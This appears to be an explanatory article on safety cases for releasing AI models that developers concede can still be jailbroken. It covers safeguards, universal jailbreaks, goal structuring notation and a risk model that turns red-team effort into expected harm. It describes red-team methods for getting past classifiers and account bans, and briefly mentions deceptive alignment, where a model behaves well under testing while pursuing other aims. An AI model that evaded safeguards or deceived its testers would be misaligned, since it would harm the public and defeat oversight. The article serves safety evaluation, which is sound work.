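# Safety cases for deploying AI models that can still be jailbroken

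## What a safety case is, and why jailbreaks remain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and offshore energy have long written them, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have adopted the idea as a way to decide whether a powerful model can be released. The decision is hardest when the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and its developer concedes that some users will get past the safeguards. Companies released several such models in 2026.

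### Safety cases and residual risk

Safety cases began in Britain. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say the practice was formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations from 1992 required safety cases for offshore installations, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had one in goal structuring notation, a diagram language for such arguments. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe a similar move in petrochemicals and transport, where companies had once assured safety by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

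Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, that means a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is the reasoning for why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports that reasoning. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who has access and which protections are running. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. The developer has to explain why passing a set of tests makes the outcome acceptable, so a list of tests alone is not a safety case. A reviewer then checks the reasoning, and a board or regulator decides.

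People disagree about how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective and that critics think they give false assurance, but that most practitioners rate them well. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases in particular because developers tend to start building the argument only when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, with tests as one step among many. An AI developer has a weaker argument if it relies mainly on not having found problems before launch.

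Safety engineers call a potential source of harm, such as the radioactive material in a nuclear plant, a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The plant cannot run without radioactive material, so its operators cannot eliminate the hazard and instead work to make a spill less likely and less damaging. Some chance of a spill always remains, and whoever is responsible for the plant must decide whether to accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it. A nuclear safety case does not have to show that a spill is impossible. Feakins and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, where jailbreaks are among the risks that remain after developers have trained a model to behave well.

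### The safeguards on a hosted model

Safeguards are the measures that keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. They work best when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's computers and users reach it over the internet. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can run a copy. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, says that users can then cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and turn off any monitoring, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses after release.

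One safeguard is refusal training, in which developers use examples and feedback to teach the model itself to decline dangerous requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, acknowledges that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. A request that the training did not prepare the model for may still bring them out. Progress has been quick. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tests the model without the further protections that are in place for customers, and uses a fixed set of prompts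 taken from attacks designed to beat older models.

Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller, that check requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. Some read the text, and others, called probes, read the model's internal activity. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a blocked request went to an older and less capable model. This happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and users can deliberately trick them, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore added a "safety margin" by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It also added a classifier that stopped one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this classifier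 flagged more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding and debugging.

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, which is one reason developers keep logs and review them later. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic requires all traffic, including that of business customers, to be retained for 30 days. Later review can catch patterns that a real-time check would miss, but only after the model's answers have gone out. Human reviewers are good at ambiguous cases, though the Frontier Model Forum points out that human review is slow, hard to scale and raises privacy concerns.

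If the review identifies an abuser, the developer can ban the account and, in severe cases, alert the police. The banned user still keeps whatever they have already obtained, and a determined person may well come back under another name.

Identity checks partly answer that, and they also address a difficulty that classifiers cannot resolve. In cybersecurity, the same request can come from a criminal or from a tester whom a company has hired to attack its own network. Anthropic observes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and it chose to block most such work on Fable 5 until it could better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. A small group of vetted organisations received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, from September, describes the same arrangement.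 Identity checks do not establish what someone intends to do, however, and they can be hard to carry out. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time and had to suspend the models for everyone.

Each of these measures has gaps, so developers stack them, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says, "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse." The GPT-5.6 system card adds that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so barriers along the chain can still stop an attacker who has completed one step.

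Stacking safeguards helps less when the layers tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose two layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one request in a hundred gets past both. If whatever fools one layer also tends to fool the other, the figure is closer to one in ten. There is some reason to worry about the second case, because the AI Security Institute has found techniques that beat whole systems. Using them, its testers obtained forbidden information that was roughly as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

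### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour or a few. A universal jailbreak uses a single technique to unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours, such as most of what an attacker would want from a model during a cyberattack. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts getting a model to say something toxic once with having a method that consistently extracts accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project requires. If severe harm does require many steps, a narrow jailbreak usually helps with only one of them, while a universal jailbreak may help with most.

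Some jailbreaks unlock nothing dangerous. A user who gets past a classifier may only have reached the safety margin, where the blocked answers were probably harmless. Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. It is hard to judge the danger from the mere fact that someone has jailbroken a model, so Anthropic and several other companies have been drafting a common severity scale.

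The term "universal jailbreak" does not have one fixed meaning. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic defined it as a jailbreak that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent. Three weeks later, it described one as unblocking an entire class of harmful behaviours. A technique that unblocked all harmful cybersecurity behaviours but no biological ones would meet the later definition but arguably not the earlier one. When a developer reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak, readers need to know which definition the testers used.

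### Why developers now concede the point

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* of 12 June 2026 that perfect jailbreak resistance did not appear possible for any provider. It said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find universal ones in time. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the government was acting on a reported jailbreak of its model. But it had taken much the same position at launch three days earlier, before the dispute, when it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was likely impossible.

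Official testers, who had no product to defend, had reached a compatible finding by then. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put this more mildly, stating that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The Institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, found one technique that drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

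Some safeguards have improved. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to devise a new universal jailbreak for the later one. This large increase comes from only two systems in one of the most heavily defended domains, and the Institute warns that a model may comply without giving accurate information that a novice could use. Defences also vary widely between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported a more than hundredfold spread. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000.

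Testers sometimes find no universal jailbreak in the best-defended models. An external bounty programme for Fable 5 produced none in over 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Searches on this scale make any remaining jailbreaks harder to find, but they cannot show that there are none, because there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

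A developer could reduce the problem by blocking far more requests, which is roughly what a wide safety margin does, but much dangerous knowledge is also useful. If Anthropic had blocked every request related to software flaws, it would have closed off many routes to misuse but made the model useless to the people who fix those flaws. Harmful and legitimate requests can look alike, so wherever a developer draws the line, it will allow some harmful ones.

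### When a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards

For years developers could admit all this with little effect on their case for release, because that case rested on an inability argument rather than on safeguards. They argued that the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, even if someone tried to use it that way. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer consults experts to set red lines for dangerous capabilities, tests whether the model crosses any of them, and leaves a buffer for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

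Jailbreaks hardly matter to an inability argument. If the model cannot help build a weapon even with its safeguards off, a user who jailbreaks it gains nothing that could cause a catastrophe. The developer must still make sure that the model's refusals did not distort its capability tests, but otherwise it can treat jailbreaks as merely embarrassing.

An inability argument fails as soon as the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, because the burden of proof lies with the developer. OpenAI tightened its internal controls when it judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September 2026 it concluded that Astra had become the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had said at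 the launch of Fable 5 that models of its class presented significant risks and could do serious damage without safeguards. An inability argument that fails for cybersecurity can still hold in another field if the model is too weak to be dangerous there.

From that point the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, even though it has already conceded that they are imperfect. Each jailbreak is then evidence against a premise the safety case depends on. A universal jailbreak might invalidate that premise entirely, at least until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

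The developers reply that their safety cases never assumed perfect safeguards. Anthropic said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. It held that this reduced Fable 5's risk to a level comparable with that of models already on the market. OpenAI likewise judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. These are claims about how much risk remains, and they could be false even if every safeguard worked as its designers expected.

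A model can be jailbroken if at least one technique, with some amount of effort, gets some user past its safeguards. It is safe enough to deploy if the expected harm from releasing it in a particular setting stays below a level that someone has the authority to accept. A model could logically meet both conditions, just as a nuclear plant can have some chance of a spill and still deserve its licence. Whether any model with dangerous abilities ever does is an empirical question. The answer depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find, how much it unlocks, and how quickly the developer notices and responds. What evidence would be enough to show that a model meets both conditions?

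## Drawing the argument in goal structuring notation

A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence such as test results. *Combining Software Evidence* calls evidence without an argument "unexplained" and an argument without evidence "unfounded". Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument so that a reader can spot either fault.

Researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation in the early 1990s. Engineers in industry wanted to present their safety reasoning at several levels of detail, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study from Britain's assessment of university research. The York team combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument with a method for breaking engineering requirements into goals. Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace were among the first companies to try the notation.

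### The elements and the links between them

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the current rules. The examples below adapt one of the Club's own examples, which is about a factory press.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
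| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a goal follows from the goals beneath it | Argue over each operating hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Inspection report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes what a claim covers | The press design |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | The list of hazards is complete |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or for a choice of strategy | Inspectors accept hazard-by-hazard arguments |
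| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond | A claim that still lacks an argument | The press stops safely if someone tampers with its cage |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. A "supported by" arrow, with a solid head, runs from a goal down to the goals or evidence that support it. An "in context of" arrow, with a hollow head, runs sideways to a context, assumption or justification. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, while a justification applies to that element alone. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Strategies only explain the reasoning, so the chain of claims should still hold if the author deletes every strategy.

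Drawing an argument in GSN makes it easier to see where to disagree, although the Club points out that this does not make the argument true.

Tim Kelly, whose doctoral thesis at York contained one of the first specifications of GSN, devised a method for building these diagrams from the top down. The author states a goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy and derives smaller goals, then repeats these steps until evidence can directly support each of the lowest goals. Sometimes the evidence turns out not to cover one of them, and the author must weaken that goal and work back up, checking every claim that depended on it.

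A developer that tried to argue "users cannot misuse this model" would soon find that its evidence did not support the claim. Its red team can show only that certain testers needed a certain number of hours to get past the safeguards. The developer would have to weaken the lowest goal to match that evidence, which would in turn require changing the top goal to a claim about how much harm to expect.

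The main alternative to GSN is claims-arguments-evidence, which *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) lists beside it. A safety case in this notation consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough.

### A claim tree for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete argument of this kind for an imaginary AI assistant that runs on the developer's computers. The assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the paper cannot use an inability argument. It presents its argument as an indented list of claims with evidence under each, which the Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes as a simplified version of GSN.

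The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not increase risk in some class X above a threshold T. Class X is a broad category of harm, such as cyberattacks. T is a level of expected harm, which the developer might measure in deaths per year or in financial damage. Three claims support C0:

- C1 narrows the problem to a single pathway Y, such as writing a computer virus, by claiming that nothing else could push the risk above T.
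- C2 is conditional. If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk through Y stays below T. This rests on the developer correcting problems in time (C2.1), on evaluations that err on the cautious side (C2.2), and on a current estimate that is below T (C2.3).
- C3 is that the safeguards will in fact stay in place.

The diagram below redraws the tree as a goal structure. It adds context and strategy lines, which Clymer and colleagues leave implicit. EVIDENCE marks a test result or record, JUDGEMENT an expert's opinion, and PROMISE something the developer says it intends to do.

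```
GOAL C0  The assistant does not raise risk in class X above T
  context   What X covers; the value of T; who has access
  strategy  Show that only pathway Y matters, then bound the risk through Y

  GOAL C1  Only pathway Y could push the risk above T
    JUDGEMENT  Experts' reading of capability tests

  GOAL C2  With safeguards and policies in force, risk through Y stays below T

    GOAL C2.1  The developer corrects the deployment within a month
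      PROMISE    Written policies

    GOAL C2.2  Evaluations give a cautious bound on risk a month ahead

      GOAL C2.2.1  The main red-team evaluation is cautious
        GOAL C2.2.1.2  The test requests are representative
          JUDGEMENT  Expert assessment
        GOAL C2.2.1.3  The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in
          EVIDENCE   Record of the one difference from deployment
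          JUDGEMENT  That difference gives novices no advantage
        GOAL C2.2.1.4  Red-teamers outmatch novice attackers
          EVIDENCE   Records of hiring, pay and access
        GOAL C2.2.1.5  The model behaves in tests as it does in use
          JUDGEMENT  Reasons why hidden misbehaviour is unlikely

      GOAL C2.2.2  The time lost to account bans is a cautious estimate
        EVIDENCE   A separate red team's attempts to evade bans
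        JUDGEMENT  Allowance for illegal methods

      GOAL C2.2.3  The model that turns effort into risk is cautious
        JUDGEMENT  Its assumptions and its inputs

      GOAL C2.2.4  It also bounds the risk if safeguards suddenly fail
        JUDGEMENT  The assumptions behind a simulation

    GOAL C2.3  The current bound is below T
      (no evidence; "follows from the definition" of T)

  GOAL C3  Safeguards stay in place or improve
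    PROMISE    Written commitments
    JUDGEMENT  No outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them
```

No goal in this structure states that the model cannot be jailbroken. C2.2 assumes that it can, because the main evaluation measures how many harmful requests each tester gets answered for a given amount of effort. C2.2.4 supposes that the safeguards stop working altogether.

In the paper's summary, C3 includes the claim that the safeguards will also "maintain effectiveness", which is the closest the paper comes to denying that the model can be jailbroken. A developer that expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually could hardly claim that. The full version of C3 is better to use because it leaves those words out.

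### Where to put the admission

Admitting that some users will get past the safeguards therefore does not contradict anything in the tree. But the admission does not appear in the tree either, and if a safety case leaves it implicit, readers may assume the case claims more than it does. GSN has three places where it can be stated.

Suppose the developer attaches the statement "Every known safeguard is vulnerable to some jailbreaks" to C0 as context. Everything beneath C0 then inherits it, and nobody could properly defend C2.2 by arguing that no jailbreaks exist. But readers tend to treat context as background. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, showed that the official definitions allow several readings. If an author attaches the definition of a control system as context, this might assert that the system in operation matches the definition, or it might just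 identify the system or point to a document for details. Only the assertion can be false, so a reader who takes the box for a label will not check it. Readers could easily mistake an admission about jailbreaks for background in the same way, and no arrow would show which claims it threatens.

An assumption is more visible, because readers know that the argument depends on it. Whether it is legitimate depends on what the developer assumes about attackers. The developer can safely assume that someone will find a universal jailbreak, because this assumes the worst and so needs no evidence. Clymer and colleagues do something similar in the simulation behind C2.2.4, where a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant then behaves as though it had no safeguards. It would not be legitimate to assume that attackers will need months to find one, because GSN does not require support for assumptions,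 and the developer would avoid having to prove the claim that the case depends on.

The 2021 standard also includes a way to draw objections. A dashed arrow runs from the objection to whatever it challenges, and a cross marks anything the objection defeats. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, objections that remain in a finished diagram may represent doubts that someone has accepted.

The Club warns authors to aim the arrow carefully. Testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. A report of that result can be accurate, but the admission casts doubt on the step from the result to a claim about how long everyone else will need to find one. In the misuse tree, the arrow should therefore challenge the reasoning that leads to C2.2. Because several goals jointly support C2.2, the author has to write out the strategy that joins them and point the arrow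 at that strategy.

A recorded doubt shows exactly which step is weak, but not how weak. The same dashed arrow could stand for a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The Club leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads up the diagram, and suggests that the author explain the decision in accompanying text. Without that explanation, a developer could draw the doubt, label it accepted and carry on as before.

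The admission is best split up. The developer can assume that jailbreaks will exist and attach that assumption to C2. If it believes that jailbreaks will be slow to find or limited in what they unlock, it should state those claims as goals and support them with evidence. It should record any remaining doubts on the diagram, such as whether outsiders will find jailbreaks more effectively than its testers, and name whoever accepted each one. The context then only has to define "safeguards" as measures that make misuse harder.

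This arrangement also helps when a doubt proves correct. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe the safety case as a "living argument" and show how to trace a change through it. The engineer puts a cross on the evidence or context that has changed, follows the arrows to every claim that relied on it, and repairs the argument. Noticing the change is often the hard part. In their example, if a warning buzzer in train cabs sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and an unwritten assumption no longer holds.

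A published universal jailbreak would be easier to notice. The cross would go on the red-team results, which would cast doubt on C2.2.1 and, through it, C2.2, C2 and C0. C2.2.4 would still hold because it already assumes that the safeguards have failed. The case would then depend largely on C2.1, the developer's promise to correct the deployment within a month.

### Leaves that rest on judgement

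Expert assessment is the only support for three goals: that the test requests are representative (C2.2.1.2), that the risk model is cautious (C2.2.3), and that it remains cautious if the safeguards collapse (C2.2.4). C1 has only slightly more support, because its experts have test results to interpret.

C2.2.3 matters most because it covers the conversion of testers' hours into expected harm. Every red-team finding must go through that conversion before it can support C2.3. The developer could double the size of its red team without making C2.2.3 any more certain.

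Expert judgement is normal in safety engineering, but reviewers usually want to know whose it is. The Safety-Critical Systems Club regards the experience and competence of the people involved as essential support for evidence produced by hand. For C2.2.3, a reviewer would want to know how the experts reached their estimates, how far they disagreed, and whether any of them stood to gain from a launch. The tree includes a condition that red-teamers have no improper incentive, such as equity in the company, but no such condition for the experts.

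Some items that Clymer and colleagues label as evidence are further claims. One, under C2.2.1.5, is that nobody who might tamper with the training data has a plausible motive to help novices develop pathogens. A GSN solution can only refer to evidence, so this claim would have to become a goal, with a hollow diamond under it until someone supported it.

C2.2.1.3 depends on expert judgement. In deployment, the developer retrains the safeguards against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the evaluation, it also retrains them whenever a tester has had three requests answered, which makes the tested system harder to exploit than the deployed one. Clymer and colleagues still count the test as cautious, because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the evaluation overstates the protection.

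C2.3 combines two claims that GSN would require the author to separate. The first, that correcting the deployment within a month keeps the risk below T, may well follow from how the developer defines its terms. The second, that the current estimate is below T, needs a number from the risk model and a solution that refers to the calculation, because no definition can establish it.

The argument also has a gap between C2 and C3. C2 holds only if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies. C3 covers the safeguards, but no goal states that the developer will follow its policies, even when that means withdrawing a profitable product. C2.1 comes closest, but its only support is the policies themselves. A record of past corrections or drills would be better evidence than the policies alone.

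### If there are many routes to harm

C1 allows the developer to study one pathway in depth and ignore the rest. If C1 is false, C0 loses its support no matter how good the work on C2 is, because C2 concerns only pathway Y.

In the full version of the tree, C1 is only the claim that no other pathway could take the risk above T, so C1 and C2 can both be true while the total risk exceeds T. For example, if T is 10 expected deaths a year, pathway Y adds 8, and all the others together add 5, the total is 13. The summary has a stricter C1, which rules out any risk in class X other than from novices using pathway Y. That solves the problem but is much harder to prove. A more practical fix would be to reserve part of T for the other pathways and limit Y to the rest.

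The stricter wording also shows that the calculation covers only novices, which is easy to overlook in the full tree. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. C1 therefore has to include the claim that the assistant would not help skilled or well-funded attackers enough to matter.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is harder to apply when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing a stand-in task that is especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If users cannot jailbreak the model for that task, they probably cannot do so for the others. A developer that concedes jailbreaks would instead have to claim that getting help with any other harmful task takes at least as long as getting help with the stand-in. It could check this on a sample of other tasks, which would provide evidence for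 a part of the tree now supported only by opinion.

The developer could instead repeat C2 for every pathway and add up the expected harms. The sum is valid even when the pathways share safeguards, but errors in the estimates will not cancel out, because if the red team has missed a universal jailbreak, the estimate is too low for every pathway that jailbreak unlocks.

This problem is probably worst in cybersecurity, where an attacker has many targets and methods to choose from.

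### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to how AI researchers construct these arguments. One of their complaints is that the researchers go from claim to evidence without giving the reasoning that connects them. Their example is a 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence.

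GSN allows a goal to rest directly on evidence, but the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns against making too large a leap. Going straight from "the press is acceptably safe" to "a safety cage surrounds the belts" leaves the reader to work out which hazard the cage addresses. By that test, the misuse tree does fairly well under C2.2, where several layers of claims separate the conclusion from the evidence, and badly under C1. Concluding from capability tests that only pathway Y matters would require showing that the list of pathways was complete, that the tests had brought out the model's full ability on each, and that the other pathways together added little risk. Clymer and colleagues could reply that they wrote an example about an imaginary model and left such details to specialists in each field. That is a fair defence of the example, but a developer that copied it would still need to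 fill the gap.

Feakins and colleagues also count the misuse example among the safety cases that focus on deployment and neglect development. They would add training changes that limit what a model knows about weapons, and management decisions about whether to build a riskier design.

The complaint only partly applies to the misuse tree. C2.1 and C3 concern what happens after release, and the policies require red-teaming for as long as the model is available. But the tree doesn't cover development. It starts with a finished model that can already do harm and addresses whether the safeguards are good enough.

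Feakins and colleagues propose a different goal structure, whose top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events, chosen as examples from many: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every goal.

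That covers the period missing from the misuse tree, but the top goal is less suited to a model that its developer knows some users will jailbreak. C0 includes a threshold, so it can be true even if some misuse succeeds, whereas the top goal's wording, "does not lead to catastrophic impact", sounds absolute. Feakins and colleagues accept elsewhere that some risk always remains, so the definitions attached to the goal would have to specify how much risk it allows.

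Clymer and colleagues could also answer that there may not be much to put under development yet. They note that removing dangerous material from the training data may not work well, partly because the same knowledge often has legitimate uses, and that current methods for erasing knowledge after training are fragile. Even partial success would be worth including, though. A jailbreak gives a user access to whatever the model can do, so any reduction in that ability still counts after the safeguards have failed, unlike most of the evidence under C2.

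## From the effort of jailbreaking to expected harm

Red teams measure the hours testers spend and the requests they get answered, while the threshold T is a level of expected harm. To compare the two, Clymer and colleagues first measure how long testers need to get harmful requests answered. They then estimate how many attackers would spend that much time, how often those attackers would succeed, and how much damage each success would do.

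The method in the misuse safety case builds on *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, an outline that the AI Security Institute, which co-wrote the safety case, published in February 2025. Under the outline, a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep retesting them, and decides whether all of this is enough. The Institute wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to check the developer's own. The outline left open what to measure and what result would be good enough. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, presents the misuse safety case as one possible answer.

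### The requests and the red team

Specialists in the relevant kind of harm write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover each stage of the pathway to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If it contained too many requests from a well-defended stage, the safeguards would look stronger than they are. The developer can substitute milder requests for those too dangerous to show to testers, but it must justify the swap, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards should not see the set, because they might tune the defences to those requests.

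The red team has two groups. The first is made up of contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. The developer pays them a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they uncover, and drops those who do much worse than the others, partly to keep the rest from getting bored. The second group takes part in a public bounty programme that pays only for requests the model answers.

Testers can send the model any input and use whatever a novice could obtain, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. They may tackle the requests in any order. This makes the test stricter than real life, because testers can start with the easiest requests, while an attacker needs particular answers at particular times.

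The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. Testers don't know the correct answer in advance, but they see their score and may try again every five minutes. This design lies between two others that Clymer and colleagues considered. One would penalise wrong submissions, which would be more realistic because bad information sets a real attacker back. The other would give testers the answers beforehand, which would be more cautious because they could see where the model had gone wrong.

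*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar exercise with real testers, who looked for one technique that would work on all eight target requests. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Testers reported their own time spent, so the exercise can measure how long a universal jailbreak takes to develop if those reports are accurate. The uplift model also requires an estimate of how much longer an attacker must spend on each further answer.

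### The evasion-cost curve

For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. If every request needs its own jailbreak, the curve climbs slowly. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays flat during the search and then rises steeply.

Account bans would disrupt this measurement by leaving testers little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their record. A separate red team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts adjust the estimate for methods the team could not try. The developer needs to run this second test only once for a given set of identity checks.

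Rapid retraining can also be hard to measure, because it starts only after someone finds a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest that if testers find few jailbreaks, the developer could make several variations of each one and give them to different testers. This would provide more measurements of how quickly retraining blocks a jailbreak.

Finally, the developer pools the curves into a probability distribution, which preserves the differences between testers. It also extends the curves beyond the period it tested. How it extends them matters most if it tests only occasionally, because the estimate then has to hold until the next round. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously instead.

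Some evaluators measure evasion cost in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each jailbroken for under $300, while the other two were not jailbroken. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice allows a budget of almost $30,000, so $300 would be little obstacle. A single price doesn't show whether the attacker pays it once or for every request.

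### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm through the pathway in question. Their model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | Probability density of the time t that a novice will spend on an attempt | Experts |
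| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds if the developer releases no model | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance if the developer releases the model without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to the model without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time a user must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team |
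| p_post(t) | Chance of success if the developer releases the model with safeguards | Calculated |

The risk R in any situation is

```
R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt
```

The integral over all possible lengths of attempt gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds, weighting each length by how common it is. Multiplying this by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected harm. The developer uses p_none to calculate R(none) and p_post to calculate R(post).

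The red team's results enter through p_post:

```
p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )
```

A novice needs r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards, and E(r) days more with them. The rule assumes that, once the requests are made, the novice's chance of success is the same in both cases. In this model, safeguards only delay people, some of whom run out of time or patience.

The uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded model and the risk with no model:

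```
U = R(post) − R(none)
```

Clymer and colleagues print p_pre in their formula for R(none), which must be a slip because they define R(none) as the risk when there is no assistant. The formula should use p_none. Using the printed formula would mean subtracting the risk of a model without safeguards, so even weak safeguards would appear to make the world safer than having no model at all.

If jailbreaking plainly takes a novice more time than the model's answers save, experts can conclude without the calculation that the novice gains nothing from the model.

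### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the risk model behaves. Suppose people make 10 attempts a year, and the time they will spend on each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so short attempts are common and very long ones are rare. Without an AI model, the chance of success after t days is 1 − exp(−t/10000). With an AI model that has no safeguards, it is 1 − exp(−t/1000), so novices progress ten times as fast. Novices make 5 requests a day.

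If the chance of success has the form 1 − exp(−t/k), the integral is 60/(60 + k). With no model, k is 10,000 and the expected number of successes is 10 × 60/10,060, or about 0.06 a year. The other rows use the same calculation, except that a universal jailbreak also delays the start.

| Situation | Chance of success after t days | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 − exp(−t/10000) | 0.06 | |
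| Model without safeguards | 1 − exp(−t/1000) | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Each request costs 0.2 days of jailbreaking | 1 − exp(−t/2000) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
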